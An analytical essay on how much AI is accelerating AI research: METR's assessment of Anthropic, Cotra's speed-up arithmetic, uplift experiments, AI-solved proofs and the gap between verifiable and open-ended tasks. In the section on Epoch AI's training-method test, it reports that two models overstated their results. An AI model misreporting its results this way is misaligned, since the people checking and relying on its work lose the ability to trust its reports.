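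The September post also announced that OpenAI had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a required success rate. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Both statements can be true, but a reader who heard only about the intern would probably expect a higher success rate. Udinmwen also reported that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which a success rate does not reflect.

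In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the effect on research as a whole. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

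In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that doubling the overall pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so methods have to improve two to three times faster for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

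| Where the speed-up is measured | Factor |
|---|---|
| Overall capability of the models | about 2 |
| Improvement in methods | 2 to 3 |
| Researchers' labour, by Cotra's calculation | about 10 |
| Researchers' labour, by staff's own informal estimates | about 12 |

Someone could therefore describe the same acceleration as twofold or tenfold, and both figures could be right. The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra acknowledges.

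The twofold figure also has consequences for Anthropic. Its safety policy defines acceleration as "dramatic" if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

### The time people save

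A simple calculation shows when AI saves time on a task. Suppose the task would take a person H hours. With AI, the person spends s hours writing instructions and c hours checking the result. The AI succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the person does the whole task by hand. On average, the person then spends

s + c + (1 − p)H

hours, and saves time only if s + c is less than pH. For an eight-hour task at the model's 50% horizon, with one hour of instructions and two of checking, the average is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 hours, a saving of only one hour. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time, the average falls to 4.6 hours. If a machine does the checking at 50% success, it falls to 5. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that a failed attempt is worthless, and optimistic in assuming that the person catches every error.

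METR's best-known experiment measured all of this time. In 2025 it recruited experienced developers to work on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* notes that they were 19% slower with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. This is a reason to be cautious about the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, although they use far better models.

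The 19% figure is now of historical interest. METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and, in its February 2026 progress report (METR, 2026), described the new data as evidence about how AI speeds up developers. By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the experiment's design a problem. If those who gain the most from AI refuse to work without it, an experiment on the remaining developers will underestimate the benefit.

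A newer design avoids this by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

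This pilot timed people's active work, which should include prompting and checking. But it compared two AI models, so it does not show how much time either saves compared with working alone. It also covered only one task, where success is easy to measure by timing a program.

Ordinary office work is harder to score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, which publishes the capability index that METR adapted for its assessment. None of the models, including the top two on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Models that fall short of this standard can still be useful, because a flawed draft saves time if it is quicker to fix than to write from scratch.

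### A training method and a set of proofs

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results, which makes their work harder to check. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

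In November, AI solved several famous mathematical problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI also released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest route between the corners of a high-dimensional solid. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts the conjecture among the big open problems in optimisation.

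The contrast is better explained by how much it takes to check each result. All of these mathematical results have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof and accepts or rejects it. People need only confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, so c in the calculation above is small even if the proof is very long. To test a training method, someone has to train a model with it, which costs money each time and may give an ambiguous answer, although Epoch could measure each model's gain in this case. Difficulty alone cannot explain the contrast, because mathematicians had failed to settle these conjectures for decades, whereas people had already invented the training method.

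The comparison has two weaknesses. Stronger models were available by November than the two that failed Epoch's test, so timing may explain some of the difference. Also, a list of solved problems omits those that AI tried and failed to solve, whereas Epoch chose its task before seeing how the models would do.

### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, works best when a computer can check success automatically.

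METR's November tests support the claim that AI models do better on verifiable tasks than on work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

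The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, because AI has improved on open-ended work too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and rated models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, with less clear feedback, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. Anthropic's faster progress might also be evidence against a widening gap, because research involves a great deal of judgement. However, people still supervised that work, and METR measured the progress with an index built from benchmarks.

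The division between verifiable and open-ended tasks is also less sharp than a "chasm". Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Automatic tests can verify much of that code, so difficulty with verification cannot be the only thing limiting the agents.

Researchers would have to measure both kinds of task on a common scale for several years to show that the gap is growing. Time horizons provide such a scale for tasks that a program can score. People have to grade open-ended tasks, and they may disagree about what counts as good work. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November tests, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.
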